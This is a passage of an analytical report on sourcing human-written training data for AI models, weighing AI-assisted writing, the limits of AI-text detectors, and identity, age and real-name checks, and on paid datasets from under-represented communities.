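The most detailed case is in *Harnessing AI for aphasia* by Allen, Brennan and colleagues (2025). Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage, and their patient, a 75-year-old former software engineer, had had it since a stroke eight years earlier. He wanted to write his autobiography but could not put the story together alone. He already dictated sentences to his phone and checked them with Grammarly. In ten weekly sessions, he wrote for 25 minutes without ChatGPT, sometimes with a clinician's help, and then for 25 minutes with it. He produced 45 sentences containing 25 errors of meaning without ChatGPT, and 49 sentences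 with no such errors and two awkward phrases when he used it. He always used ChatGPT second, after he had already worked on the topic, which may have improved those results.

He preferred the instruction "edit the following", because ChatGPT sometimes wrote long, complicated sentences. He finished the book and gave printed copies to friends and family. A year later, he was no longer using ChatGPT to edit his emails and social media posts. A strict rule against AI-assisted text would admit those later emails and posts but exclude his book about his life.

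*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism from Reddit, X and Tumblr. Some writers used ChatGPT to get started, or to organise what one called "the rambles of my autistic brain". Others used it to soften blunt messages or to explain what a colleague's message implied. One used it "to sound less like an AI". Several feared losing their own voice. One person who had come to run every email through ChatGPT called the result "the ultimate masking" (masking is the tiring habit of hiding autistic traits to fit in). Others refused to use it because of its effects on artists or the environment, so a collection that includes AI-assisted text still needs unassisted text to represent autistic people. The study kept only posts that mentioned ChatGPT and used an AI model to filter them, so its sample is a poor guide to autistic people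 in general.

*LaMPost* (2022) describes a prototype AI email-writing program built for people with dyslexia before ChatGPT existed. It notes that their difficulties go beyond spelling to what some call a "fear of the blank page", but also raises the worry that a machine that writes for people may take away their control. *NeuroBridge* (2025) cites a study in which autistic workers preferred language models to colleagues for help with communication because the models were always available, neutral and private.

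*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites some interviews and first-person accounts from blind people and people who communicate through speech devices, but much of this evidence concerns reading or describing images. There is even less evidence on ADHD and motor impairments. The overview also cites research in which disabled people found models' explanations of prejudice against them "cold, calculated, and condescending". An assistant that writes this way could weaken a disabled writer's argument while correcting its grammar.

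Not every disabled writer finds AI assistance worthwhile. *An Autoethnographic Case Study of Generative Artificial Intelligence's Utility for Accessibility* (2023) combines two researchers' experiences into one person, "Mia", who has brain fog from a chronic illness. Mia writes quickly and avoided drafting with AI because restoring their own voice took longer than writing. When Mia had AI summarize a paper they knew well, the summary made the paper seem to recommend asking caregivers instead of chronically ill people. Substituting caregivers' views in this way would make data about disabled people's values unreliable.

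These studies contain little about detection, but writers have reasons to fear it. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Twice as many Black teenagers reported this as white or Latino ones. Human readers can penalise AI use too. Isley and colleagues estimated that applicants who used AI were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to be admitted, after adjusting for other differences between applicants, even though the admissions office ran no detector.

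### From spelling correction to full drafts

AI assistance takes many forms, and the risk to a writer's opinion does not simply grow with the number of words the AI supplies.

| Kind of help | What the AI supplies | Main risk to the author's view |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | A few letters | Almost none |
| Translation | Every word | Lost shades of meaning, worse in low-resource languages |
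| Grammar correction | Small changes of wording | A lost "perhaps" or "I think" |
| Rephrasing | Tone and sentence structure | Anger, doubt or emphasis disappears |
| Autocomplete | The next few words | The writer accepts an example or reason they would not have chosen |
| Expanding notes | Reasons and examples | The text gives reasons the author never had |
| Full drafting from a topic | The position itself | The author may never have held the view |

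A text stops being evidence of its author's views when the AI has chosen a claim, or how strongly to make it, and the author has not considered that choice. This can happen at several levels of AI assistance. Three words from an autocomplete system could reverse an author's opinion, even though a good translation preserves it while replacing every word. A person who asks for a full draft, challenges its claims and rewrites the conclusion may express themselves better than one who accepts every grammar correction unread.

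In one post in Ma and colleagues' study, the writer had asked a colleague three times in a week and received only vague answers, and wanted to tell them so and say that "end users are furious". ChatGPT turned this into a calm request for the colleague to take the lead. The new version kept the request, which the writer needed at work, but removed the judgement that the colleague had behaved badly, and a model learning values would need that judgement.

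*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports a 2026 experiment in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, were allowed to use a chatbot. Of the 55, 28 had it write less than 40% of their text, including 12 who generated none. Their essays resembled those of the 45 people without AI, and the large rise in neutral essays appeared only among those who used it more. But participants chose how much help to take, so the heavy users may have been people who had no firm opinion to begin with. The heavy users felt that their essays were less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

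The same researchers gave three AI models 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. Even when told to make minimal edits or correct only grammar, the models shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction, as measured numerically. Minimal edits cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. One grammar edit removed "perhaps" from a student's "perhaps America is not ready". Grammar correction may therefore not be harmless, though the models had also received an expert's comments on each essay, some of which asked for changes of content. The researchers give examples of altered conclusions but do not report how many essays changed sides.

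### What detectors make of edited text

A rule that permitted light AI editing but forbade AI drafting would need a way to tell them apart. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors on 306 abstracts published between 2013 and 2015, before ChatGPT existed, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash make three new versions of each abstract.

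| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| AI edit of the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| AI edit with the full article supplied | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| New abstract that AI wrote from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

The editing was heavier than the paper's label, "light refine", suggests. The instructions called for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, so the test does not show how often detectors flag text that has only had its grammar corrected. AI had been involved, so the flags would be correct under a rule against all AI help. They would be errors only under a rule meant to keep people's own ideas, however they are worded.

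A detector cannot apply that second rule. Flags became more common as the AI did more, but even the new abstracts summarised the human authors' own findings. A student who invents a position with AI and a researcher who has AI summarise ten years of work could get the same score.

The detectors also wouldn't stop people who want to hide AI use. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI versions through a commercial program designed to evade detection, Pangram flagged 1.5% of them and GPTZero flagged 4.0%. Honest writers who accepted some AI editing would be excluded from the collection more often than people who disguised a full AI draft.

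The losses would also vary by subject. In a second set of abstracts, from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 92% of the AI-edited ones in theology, 86% in political science and 70% in computer science. Theology and political science are more likely than computer science to contain moral argument.

### The case for excluding assisted writing

The best argument for excluding AI-assisted text is that assistance can change what writers think, so their approval of a text is weak evidence that its views are their own. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI assistant offered suggestions biased towards one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting by felons, according to Science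 News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's position both in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards, and most did not notice the bias.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people before or after the task did not stop biased suggestions from shifting their attitudes, and that these suggestions had more effect than reading ready-made arguments. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, offered a possible explanation after an earlier experiment, which is that people feel they are expressing their own thoughts "with some aid".

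The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the experiments show that suggestions can shift people's views but not how much an ordinary assistant shifts them. Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect on voters from ordinary chatbot conversations, though autocomplete may work differently. Excluding assisted text would not completely remove these shifts, because they also appeared in the survey after the writing task, though it is uncertain how long they last.

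AI suggestions can also make different cultures' writing more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans each wrote four short pieces in English, about a favourite food, a public figure, a festival and a request for leave from work. Some participants, chosen at random, got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. The average similarity between Indian and American pieces, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. A classifier guessed the writer's country correctly 90.6% of the time when the pieces were written without AI and 83.5% when they were written with it. For the leave request alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

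Grammatical errors fell by similar amounts in both groups, so better grammar does not explain the change. Some of the loss was in content. One Indian participant writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while another, writing with AI, described a festival "filled with happiness and warmth". Indian participants also relied more on the suggestions. AI supplied about 53% of their text, compared with 42% of the Americans'.

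The effect is real but modest. The significance test for similarity overstates the certainty because it treated nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote the essays. The Indian participants were mostly graduates who took part in paid online studies in English. A classifier still identified essays as Indian or American correctly 83.5% of the time, so much of the difference in style remained.

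For an estimate of average opinion, this kind of blending is a weaker reason for exclusion than it seems. Suppose assisted writers are a share m of the population, their real views differ from everyone else's by g points, and AI moves their text a fraction k of the way towards everyone else. Including the text causes an error of

m × k × g

and excluding it causes an error of m × g, as if k were 1. If AI moves a group's text 30% of the way, including it leaves less than a third of the error that exclusion would cause. Exclusion does better if the AI pushes the text well past everyone else's views or in some other direction, as a deliberately biased assistant might, or if the shifts build up over many rounds of training.

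### Keeping the author's own view

Developers could ask for the author's draft or prompt along with the finished text. The data would then include the angry message to the colleague in the writer's own words, which would satisfy even a strict verified-human rule. Karr and colleagues recommend drafts and revision histories as better evidence than a detector's score. But many people will not want to share their drafts, and a quality filter might reject sentences like those the man with aphasia wrote unaided. Autocomplete leaves no separate draft, but software can record which suggestions a writer accepts, as Agarwal and colleagues did to calculate AI's share of each essay.

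A second option is to label each text with the kind of help its author had, so that developers can train with and without the heavily assisted texts and compare the results. The labels depend on honesty, and the master's applicants show how unreliable declarations can be when AI use is forbidden and risky to admit. People would have less reason to lie to a collector who accepts assisted writing and pays the same for it.

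Authors can also confirm that a text expresses their view. *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication* (Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype app that lets people with aphasia do this. The app records the user's broken speech, and a language model offers several complete versions. The user picks the one that conveys the intended meaning and can edit it before the app speaks it aloud. Four people with aphasia and one carer evaluated the prototype and found it easy to use, but wanted it to be faster and more accurate. Someone whose aphasia also affects reading or understanding might struggle to check the versions.

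When asked to confirm the text, an author who reads carefully would notice a lost "perhaps", but not that the assistant had already changed their opinion. A collector could guard against that by asking people to rate their view before the assistant starts and again after they finish. If the two ratings differ, the first is better evidence of what the person thought without AI, and the text can still supply their reasons. For people who find writing hard, the first question can be asked aloud and answered yes or no, as the R-SPEAK researchers did in parts of their own planning meetings.

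## Identity checks and the people who cannot or will not pass them

A collector who asks people to confirm that a text expresses their view also has to know that a person is answering. The collector can ask for proof that someone is human, that they have not already taken part, or that they are who they say they are. A collection of essays may need only proof that its authors are human. An opinion poll also needs proof that each person takes part only once, because someone with 500 accounts would otherwise count 500 times. Collectors rarely need names, except to pay contributors or to confirm their age or country.

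None of these checks shows who wrote a text. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes that websites admit only visitors with an anonymous proof of personhood, but concedes that a person may vouch for a page that a machine wrote. A collector would still need supervised writing or a detector to confirm that people wrote the text.

### How the checks work

The usual test of humanness is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Porcelli cites a program that passes every challenge in one of Google's versions in no more attempts than a person needs. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) cites a study in which only 48.5% of people solved a CAPTCHA on the first try, and notes that no puzzle can be fully accessible to everyone. Collectors who want real assurance that a contributor is human therefore have to ask for more than a CAPTCHA.

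A government-ID check usually asks for a selfie and a photograph of a passport or identity card. Software judges whether the document looks genuine and whether the faces match, and the collector or a contractor then knows the person's legal name. The check shuts out people who have no documents or whose documents no longer fit them, such as a transgender woman whose card still shows her old name. It also deters people who fear a leak. In American states that require age checks, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify, Porcelli notes. AI tools can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024, *Personhood credentials*), so the check does not reliably keep machines out either.

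*BioBind* (2026) describes World ID, the best-known biometric credential. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises, and the system checks that the person has not enrolled before. It then issues a credential, and a later face check can confirm that the same person is still using it. World says it has verified about 18 million people, or 0.2% of the world's population. The system excludes people who live far from an Orb, whose eyes it cannot scan, or who will not give their biometrics to a private company. Some governments have restricted World's data collection.

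Uniqueness gets harder to check as enrolment grows, because each newcomer can be confused with more people. If two people's irises match by mistake with probability ε, then enrolling N people produces about

ε × N² / 2

false matches, and each could turn away someone who has never enrolled. At an invented error rate of one in a trillion, that is about 160 false matches among 18 million people, but 32 million among 8 billion.

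A privacy-preserving credential separates the check from its later use. An issuer, such as a government, checks a person once by whatever method it prefers, and the person's phone then holds a secret. In a typical design, the phone works out a different name for each site:

pseudonym = f(secret, site)

With what Adler and colleagues call a personhood credential, a person's phone uses a stored secret to compute a different pseudonym for each site. The function it uses is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that an issuer approved the secret without revealing it. Someone who returns to the same site has the same pseudonym and cannot answer twice, but two sites cannot tell that they have a visitor in common. The credential hides names from collectors, but it excludes everyone the issuer turned away and people who have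 no suitable device.

### People who cannot pass

The World Bank now estimates that about 800 million people, roughly one in ten, have no official identification, down from 850 million in 2021 and over a billion in 2017. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) puts 412 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, about a third of the people there. More than half of the 800 million are children whose births nobody registered.

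The gap in ID ownership between men and women exceeds 5 percentage points in nine countries, eight of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and in Niger it exceeds 20. In the countries with large gaps, 47% of women without ID said they would have to travel too far to register, and 42% lacked the papers they needed to apply. At least 90 countries require a birth certificate from everyone who registers, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*, so not getting one in childhood can keep an adult from getting any other identity document.

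Far more people have some ID but cannot use it online. *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026), a World Bank presentation, reports that over 2.8 billion people, including 1.8 billion adults, lack access to an online government identity. Where such identities exist, men are often more likely than women to have one, by 11 percentage points in Turkey and 9 in Indonesia, though in Mongolia women are more likely to have one by 8 points.

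Migrants and refugees are harder to count. At least 94 countries let non-nationals register for their main ID system, but many others may not. The UN refugee agency's *Global Trends* (UNHCR, 2026) counts refugees, asylum-seekers and stateless people (those whom no country recognises as citizens). *New Data Shed Light on Temporary and “Liminal” Statuses* (Center for Migration Studies of New York) estimates the number of undocumented immigrants in the United States, and *The Irregular Migrant Population in Europe* (Kierans and Vargas Silva, 2024) does the same for Europe. None of these figures shows how many people would fail an identity check.

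| Group | Estimate | Why the number who would fail is different |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees | 41.6 million | Many have papers from the host country or a UN agency |
| Asylum-seekers | Almost 9 million | Many have temporary papers |
| Stateless people | 4.5 million reported | The true number is probably much higher, but some have papers |
| Undocumented immigrants in the United States | 14.6 million | 37% have a temporary status, and others have a foreign passport |
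| Irregular migrants in the European countries studied | 2.6–3.2 million | Many have a foreign passport |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

The type of identity check can matter more than the decision to have one. Fewer than 400 million adults, under 7% of the world's total, lack any official ID. If they differ from everyone else by 10 points on some question, leaving them out shifts the overall estimate by less than 0.7 points, compared with the 1.1 points that contamination might cause on the figures used earlier. A rule that accepted only online government identities would exclude about 30% of adults, and the same 10-point difference would cause a 3-point error.

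Many people without ID are already missing from the web. Women's World Banking counts 155 countries where people need ID to register a mobile phone, so an identity check on web text would exclude fewer writers than the 800 million people who lack ID. The check would matter more to a project that interviewed people in rural Niger, where it could exclude the people the project was meant to reach.

### People who will not

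No study described here has trained one model on text from verified people and another on text from anyone. The evidence about people who refuse identity checks comes from forums and social networks, so it applies to training data only by analogy.

People may refuse identity checks because being identified can put them in danger. Chinese police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new virus in a private chat. In Bangladesh, extremists murdered four secular bloggers in 2015 after a list of atheist writers had circulated. Egyptian police have used dating apps to find and arrest gay men. People in such danger may be willing to write only under a false name.

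The people who stay silent differ from the rest on the question a collector is asking, as do writers who refuse to let AI train on their work. Suppose 30% of people in a country think gay sex should be legal, and half of those supporters refuse to answer anyone who knows their name, while everyone else answers. Support then appears to be about 18%, and reweighting by age and sex would not correct the error.

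Some people lose their accounts over names they use every day. In 2014, after one user reported several hundred accounts as fake, Facebook suspended drag performers who used their stage names. It also locked out Native Americans whose surnames it mistook for fake ones. The company apologised to the performers, and in late 2015 it began letting people explain special circumstances, but it kept the real-name rule. These cases show who the policy can harm and how a hostile user can exploit it, but not how many people left or what they would have written.

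### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea provides the best measurements. From July 2007, websites with more than 300,000 daily visitors had to verify users' identities before letting them post, and in 2009 the threshold fell to 100,000. Sites checked users' national registration numbers but could still display nicknames. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared posts on a political forum that used nicknames with posts on a newspaper forum that already showed real names.

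On the nickname forum, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law to 3.7% in the 60 days after it. Over the same weeks of 2006, it had risen from 5.9% to 6.7%. The share of posts with slanderous expressions also fell. The paper reports a drop from 31.2% to 22.7%, but the second figure should be about 28% based on its own counts of posts. The newspaper forum changed much less.

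The list of 52 slanderous expressions included vulgar nicknames for the president and other politicians, so some of what disappeared was political contempt, not just rudeness. A model trained on the later posts would represent the public as somewhat more respectful of its leaders than it had been a few weeks earlier.

The law had less effect on how many people posted. Daily posts on the nickname forum fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, but the counts for the full 60 days imply a fall of only 2% or 3%, and posting rose over six months. Cho and Kim conclude that participation depended more on the news than on the law.

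A forum's total can stay the same while the people writing on it change. Of the people who had posted on the nickname forum in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the month after, compared with 37% at the same point in 2006. On the newspaper forum, 54% posted again, compared with 43% in 2006. The individual results also suggest that people who had posted once dropped out more than heavy users did. If so, the rule gave an even larger share of the forum to its most prolific writers, who already have too much weight in web text.

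This experiment probably understates the effect of a new identity check. Most large Korean sites already verified people when they signed up, and existing members did not have to do anything when the law took effect. The law may have mainly reminded them that the authorities could trace them. Nearly every Korean adult also had a registration number, so the study provides little evidence about people without ID.

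The fear of being traced was reasonable. In January 2009 prosecutors arrested a blogger known as Minerva, who had predicted the collapse of Lehman Brothers and criticised the government's economic policy. A court acquitted him that April. Stored identity data also attracted thieves, and Global Voices reports that one breach exposed the personal information of over 35 million Koreans.

In August 2012 South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule requiring real names online. The judges said it discouraged dissent because people feared punishment, as Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*. By then the rule's benefits looked small, since the communications regulator had found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). But in 2022 the court upheld an identity check for message boards run by public institutions,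 by five votes to four, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

### China's network identity

China's Internet ID hides a person's name from websites but not from the state. Nationality For All's *China* (2026) explains that residents enrol voluntarily through a government app, with an identity document, a face scan and a phone number. China Daily, a state newspaper, presents the system as a way to verify people anonymously and keep their names and ID numbers off the internet. It reported in 2025 that the app had over 16 million downloads, few for a country with more than a billion internet users.

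The ID may protect users' privacy from companies, as claimed, but critics worry about the government that issues it. One critic warned, according to Egypt Independent, that a central ID would make it much easier for the government to erase someone from several platforms at once. ARTICLE 19's *China* (2025), written with Chinese Human Rights Defenders, argues that the system will hinder human rights work. These are predictions by people who know the country well, but they include no before-and-after count of posts like the one from South Korea. Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway, because Chinese platforms already required real-name registration and censors already removed posts.

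A collector's promise of anonymity has to cover the issuer as well as the website, because a pseudonym does little to protect a dissident if the police can look up who is behind it.

### Age checks and what minors write

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required major social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026) reports that Meta removed about 1.5 million accounts from Facebook and Instagram in the first year. One child can have several accounts or sign up again, so this figure does not show how many children were affected.

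Australia's online safety regulator surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and about three months after. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). The share who had used one in the past four weeks fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%. Children can often read or watch without logging in, or through a relative's profile, but they generally need an account to post. So the law may reduce how much children write more than how much they read, although the survey did not count posts.

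Enforcement was still patchy, since half of the children who kept an account said a platform had not asked them to confirm their age. If enforcement improves, the written record of Australians under 16 will shrink further. Crawlers already miss most of Instagram and Snapchat, so the loss to public text will be smaller than the loss of accounts, except perhaps on Reddit. Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's High Court, which is considering whether it restricts political communication too much.

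Age checks also affect adults, who may have to show a document or let software estimate their age from their face. Adults who refuse both may lose their accounts, as children do. Dozens of countries and the European Union have adopted similar rules or are working on them, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16*. A developer who treats text from age-checked platforms as verified-human data will therefore have little text from people under 16 in those countries, and a date cutoff also leaves out young adults. Protecting children from social media may be worth that loss, but developers would then have to learn children's views some other way.

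### Several issuers

Adler and colleagues argue that a credential system can offer both anonymity and uniqueness. In their proposal, each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and issuers and websites cannot trace what the person does with it, even by working together. People could choose among issuers that rely on government documents, biometrics or personal connections. For example, a Venezuelan who distrusts the government could get a credential from a foreign charity, and someone who refuses an iris scan could get one with a passport.

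The proposal avoids the main objection to real-name rules because websites never receive a name. It does not remove the fear of exposure, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people may stay silent if they merely believe someone can identify them. In interviews with 23 people, Ide and Sharma found scepticism about the new technology's "unknown risk", and some participants wanted the government to supervise it. That sample is too small to show how common either view is. But a safeguard that reassures one person can frighten another, which supports the case for several issuers.

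More issuers also weaken uniqueness, since someone with credentials from five issuers can count five times. Suppose that 1% of people do this, that all of them approve of some practice, and that half of everyone else does. True approval is 50.5%, but the collector would measure 52.4%. Using a single issuer would avoid that error of almost 2 points. But if that issuer turned away a fifth of the population, and approval among those people differed from the rest by 10 points, the error would be 2 points. With these invented numbers the two errors are about the same size, and a collector could reduce the error from duplicates by checking for near-identical answers.

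Later designs are still at an early stage. Porcelli's would use the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer. An issuer would check a person's wallet and sign a limited number of tokens without seeing them, so it could not recognise the tokens when the person used them. The EU's age-check app works similarly but covers only a person's age, and the European Commission has urged member states to offer it by the end of 2026. Porcelli describes personhood credentials as a concept that has not been deployed, so there is no record yet of whom they exclude.

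Someone with no wallet would get no tokens under Porcelli's design, and a state could cut off a person's supply by withdrawing their identity data. Adler and colleagues note that refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and warn that hostile governments could deny them to dissidents. Their proposal works for these people only if another issuer can reach them and they trust that issuer.

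The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people from Myanmar, show how demanding that condition is. They make up 1.8 million of the 4.5 million stateless people UNHCR reports, and about 1.2 million Rohingya live as refugees in Bangladesh. UNHCR registers them there with biometrics, so it could in principle issue credentials to people whom no state recognises. But Bangladesh registered refugees jointly with UNHCR and passed their data to the government of Myanmar, which they had fled. A Rohingya refugee could reasonably hesitate to give an iris scan even to someone who promised to keep it private.

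Some existing systems verify people without involving a state. BrightID analyzes people's connections to one another, and Proof of Humanity relies on existing members to vouch for new ones. These systems could help someone without papers, but they require a device and acquaintances who are already members. A map of who knows whom is also dangerous for a banned church or a gay community if anyone can read it.

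Collectors can solve much of this problem in person. Many countries dip voters' fingers in indelible ink so that nobody votes twice, and an interviewer visiting a refugee camp for a few days could do the same. The interviewer would not need to record names, because the ink would show who had already taken part. It would also work for people who have neither a document nor a phone.

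## Commissioning human-written data from missing communities

Interviewing people in a refugee camp requires paying the interviewer and usually the respondents. Several projects have paid or organised people to supply speech, text or ratings that the web lacks. A verified-human rule would admit most of this data, but a strict date cutoff would exclude nearly all of it, because most of the work has happened since 2022.

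### Recording languages that people mostly speak

African Next Voices recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, according to Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025). The project's leaders, Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare, explain in *African languages for AI* (2025) that local universities and organisations recruited people of varied ages and education, asked for their consent and paid them. The recordings include people reading aloud and people talking freely about daily life, health, money or farming. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) gives the eventual goal as tens of thousands of hours in up to twenty languages. Google has since funded a similar collection of over 11,000 hours in 21 African languages, described in its *Introducing WAXAL*, but only about 1,250 of those hours have transcripts for training speech recognition.

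These recordings are for training speech-to-text software, so they contain little that is directly about right and wrong. But where people mostly talk rather than write, a developer needs such software before it can collect opinions from many people.

*AfriVoices-KE* (2026), which describes a speech project in Kenya, reports its costs in unusual detail. The project paid speakers $16 for each hour of usable recording. It also covered field workers' travel, lodging, meals and refreshments, and paid the Maasai and Somali recruiters about $5.50 for every person who completed an hour. In Nigeria, according to *NaijaS2ST* (2026), more than 250 people earned $15 each for reading about 250 sentences aloud, and translators earned 50 cents a sentence.

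Mozilla's Common Voice relies mainly on volunteers, who read sentences into a website and check one another's recordings. In December 2025 it had 38,932 hours of speech in 289 languages (Mozilla Common Voice, *MCV Scripted Speech 24.0 and Spontaneous Speech 2.0*, 2025). A language's collection can grow very fast once its community organises. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that the Pashto collection grew from 1.49 hours in mid-2023 to 2,768.7 in 2025, although volunteers had validated only about a third of it. In 2026 the project added seven more languages and another 598 hours of read speech (Mozilla Common Voice, *MCV Scripted Speech v26.0 and Spontaneous Speech v4.0*).

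Other volunteers work on text. Masakhane, a network of African researchers that began in 2019, builds translation and other datasets in its members' languages, and African Next Voices draws on its work. About 3,000 volunteers in 119 countries wrote or corrected some 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages for Aya, which the research lab of the AI company Cohere released in 2024. Of these projects, Aya produced the data most like the sample answers that developers use in fine-tuning.

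### Asking people what they want from a model

Fewer projects collect data on people's values. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people discuss important or controversial subjects with 21 language models and rate the replies. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset for which people in five countries repeatedly chose the best of four answers.

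| Dataset | Contributors | Languages | Recruitment and pay | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | English | Prolific, £9 an hour | 27,172 comparisons |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | English | A survey company | 1,127 proposed rules, 38,252 votes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | A data-labelling platform, $28–90 an hour | 233,319 comparisons |

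PRISM provides direct evidence that the choice of raters matters. Kirk and colleagues drew groups of 100 Americans, let each group pick its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited other people. When only white people chose, non-white people tended to get a model they liked less than the one a representative group would have picked. No model suited everyone, and even the most popular had at most a 45% chance of being someone's first choice out of four.

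In the constitution project, run with Anthropic, software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes. A rule's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the effective threshold of 0.723. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, but its survey answers matched those of every American political group 2 to 3 points less closely, probably because it declined to give opinions more often.

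*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares partly answers the objection, since strong dissent in either group is enough to defeat a rule. But the software found only two groups. If a minority made up 5% of each and unanimously rejected a rule that everyone else supported, the rule would still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

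Community Alignment addresses a gap that recruitment alone cannot fix, because people cannot choose an answer the model never offers, such as religious comfort for a grieving user. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that the values 21 models expressed in English aligned with only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time. When they asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. People contributing to the dataset choose between answers generated this way, so a rule against all AI text would exclude it even though humans made the choices.

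Researchers were still using Community Alignment in late 2026. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that raters in the dataset's English portion chose the single most agreeable of the four answers only 4.8% of the time, so they were not simply rewarding flattery.

In the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, participants answer open questions in their own words and vote on one another's answers. This lets them raise points the organisers had not thought of, which a fixed list of options does not allow.

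### From recruitment to a trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected feedback from particular groups and traced its effect on a model trained with it. They took prompts about gender from existing test sets and had a model without safety training answer them. They kept 1,761 prompt-answer pairs, machine-translated them into German and had a native speaker check the translations. They then recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

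People who rated the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. Black participants found the answers more emotionally aware than White participants did, and men found them less toxic than women did.

The researchers then trained seven models separately on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. They used direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored nearly 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and women's ratings produced slightly less toxic models than men's.

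So the source of the ratings did change the models, though not by much. It is unclear whether the change served the groups concerned. Black participants had rated the original answers more generously, so training on their ratings may have changed the model less. An AI judge scored that model lower as a result, and nobody asked Black users which model they preferred.

Developers who recruit raters from a minority may also end up discarding their ratings by taking a majority vote. In the same study, training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. Having more examples could explain some of that advantage, but averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all.

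In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on Community Alignment brings a model closer to a particular country's culture. They trained a small Llama model on the ratings from India or Brazil and compared its answers to everyday dilemmas with the country's scores on nine cultural dimensions, such as respect for hierarchy. The Indian ratings brought the model moderately closer to India, but the Brazilian ratings, though more numerous, did not bring it closer to Brazil. The target scores came from surveys of middle managers, so Brazilians in other jobs might have judged the result differently.

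### What one missing group costs

Published pay rates give a rough price for bringing a group up to its share of the population. If the group makes up a share s of the population and a share c of a dataset with N comparisons, the number of new comparisons it must supply is

N × (s − c) / (1 − s)

The division is necessary because every addition also enlarges the dataset.

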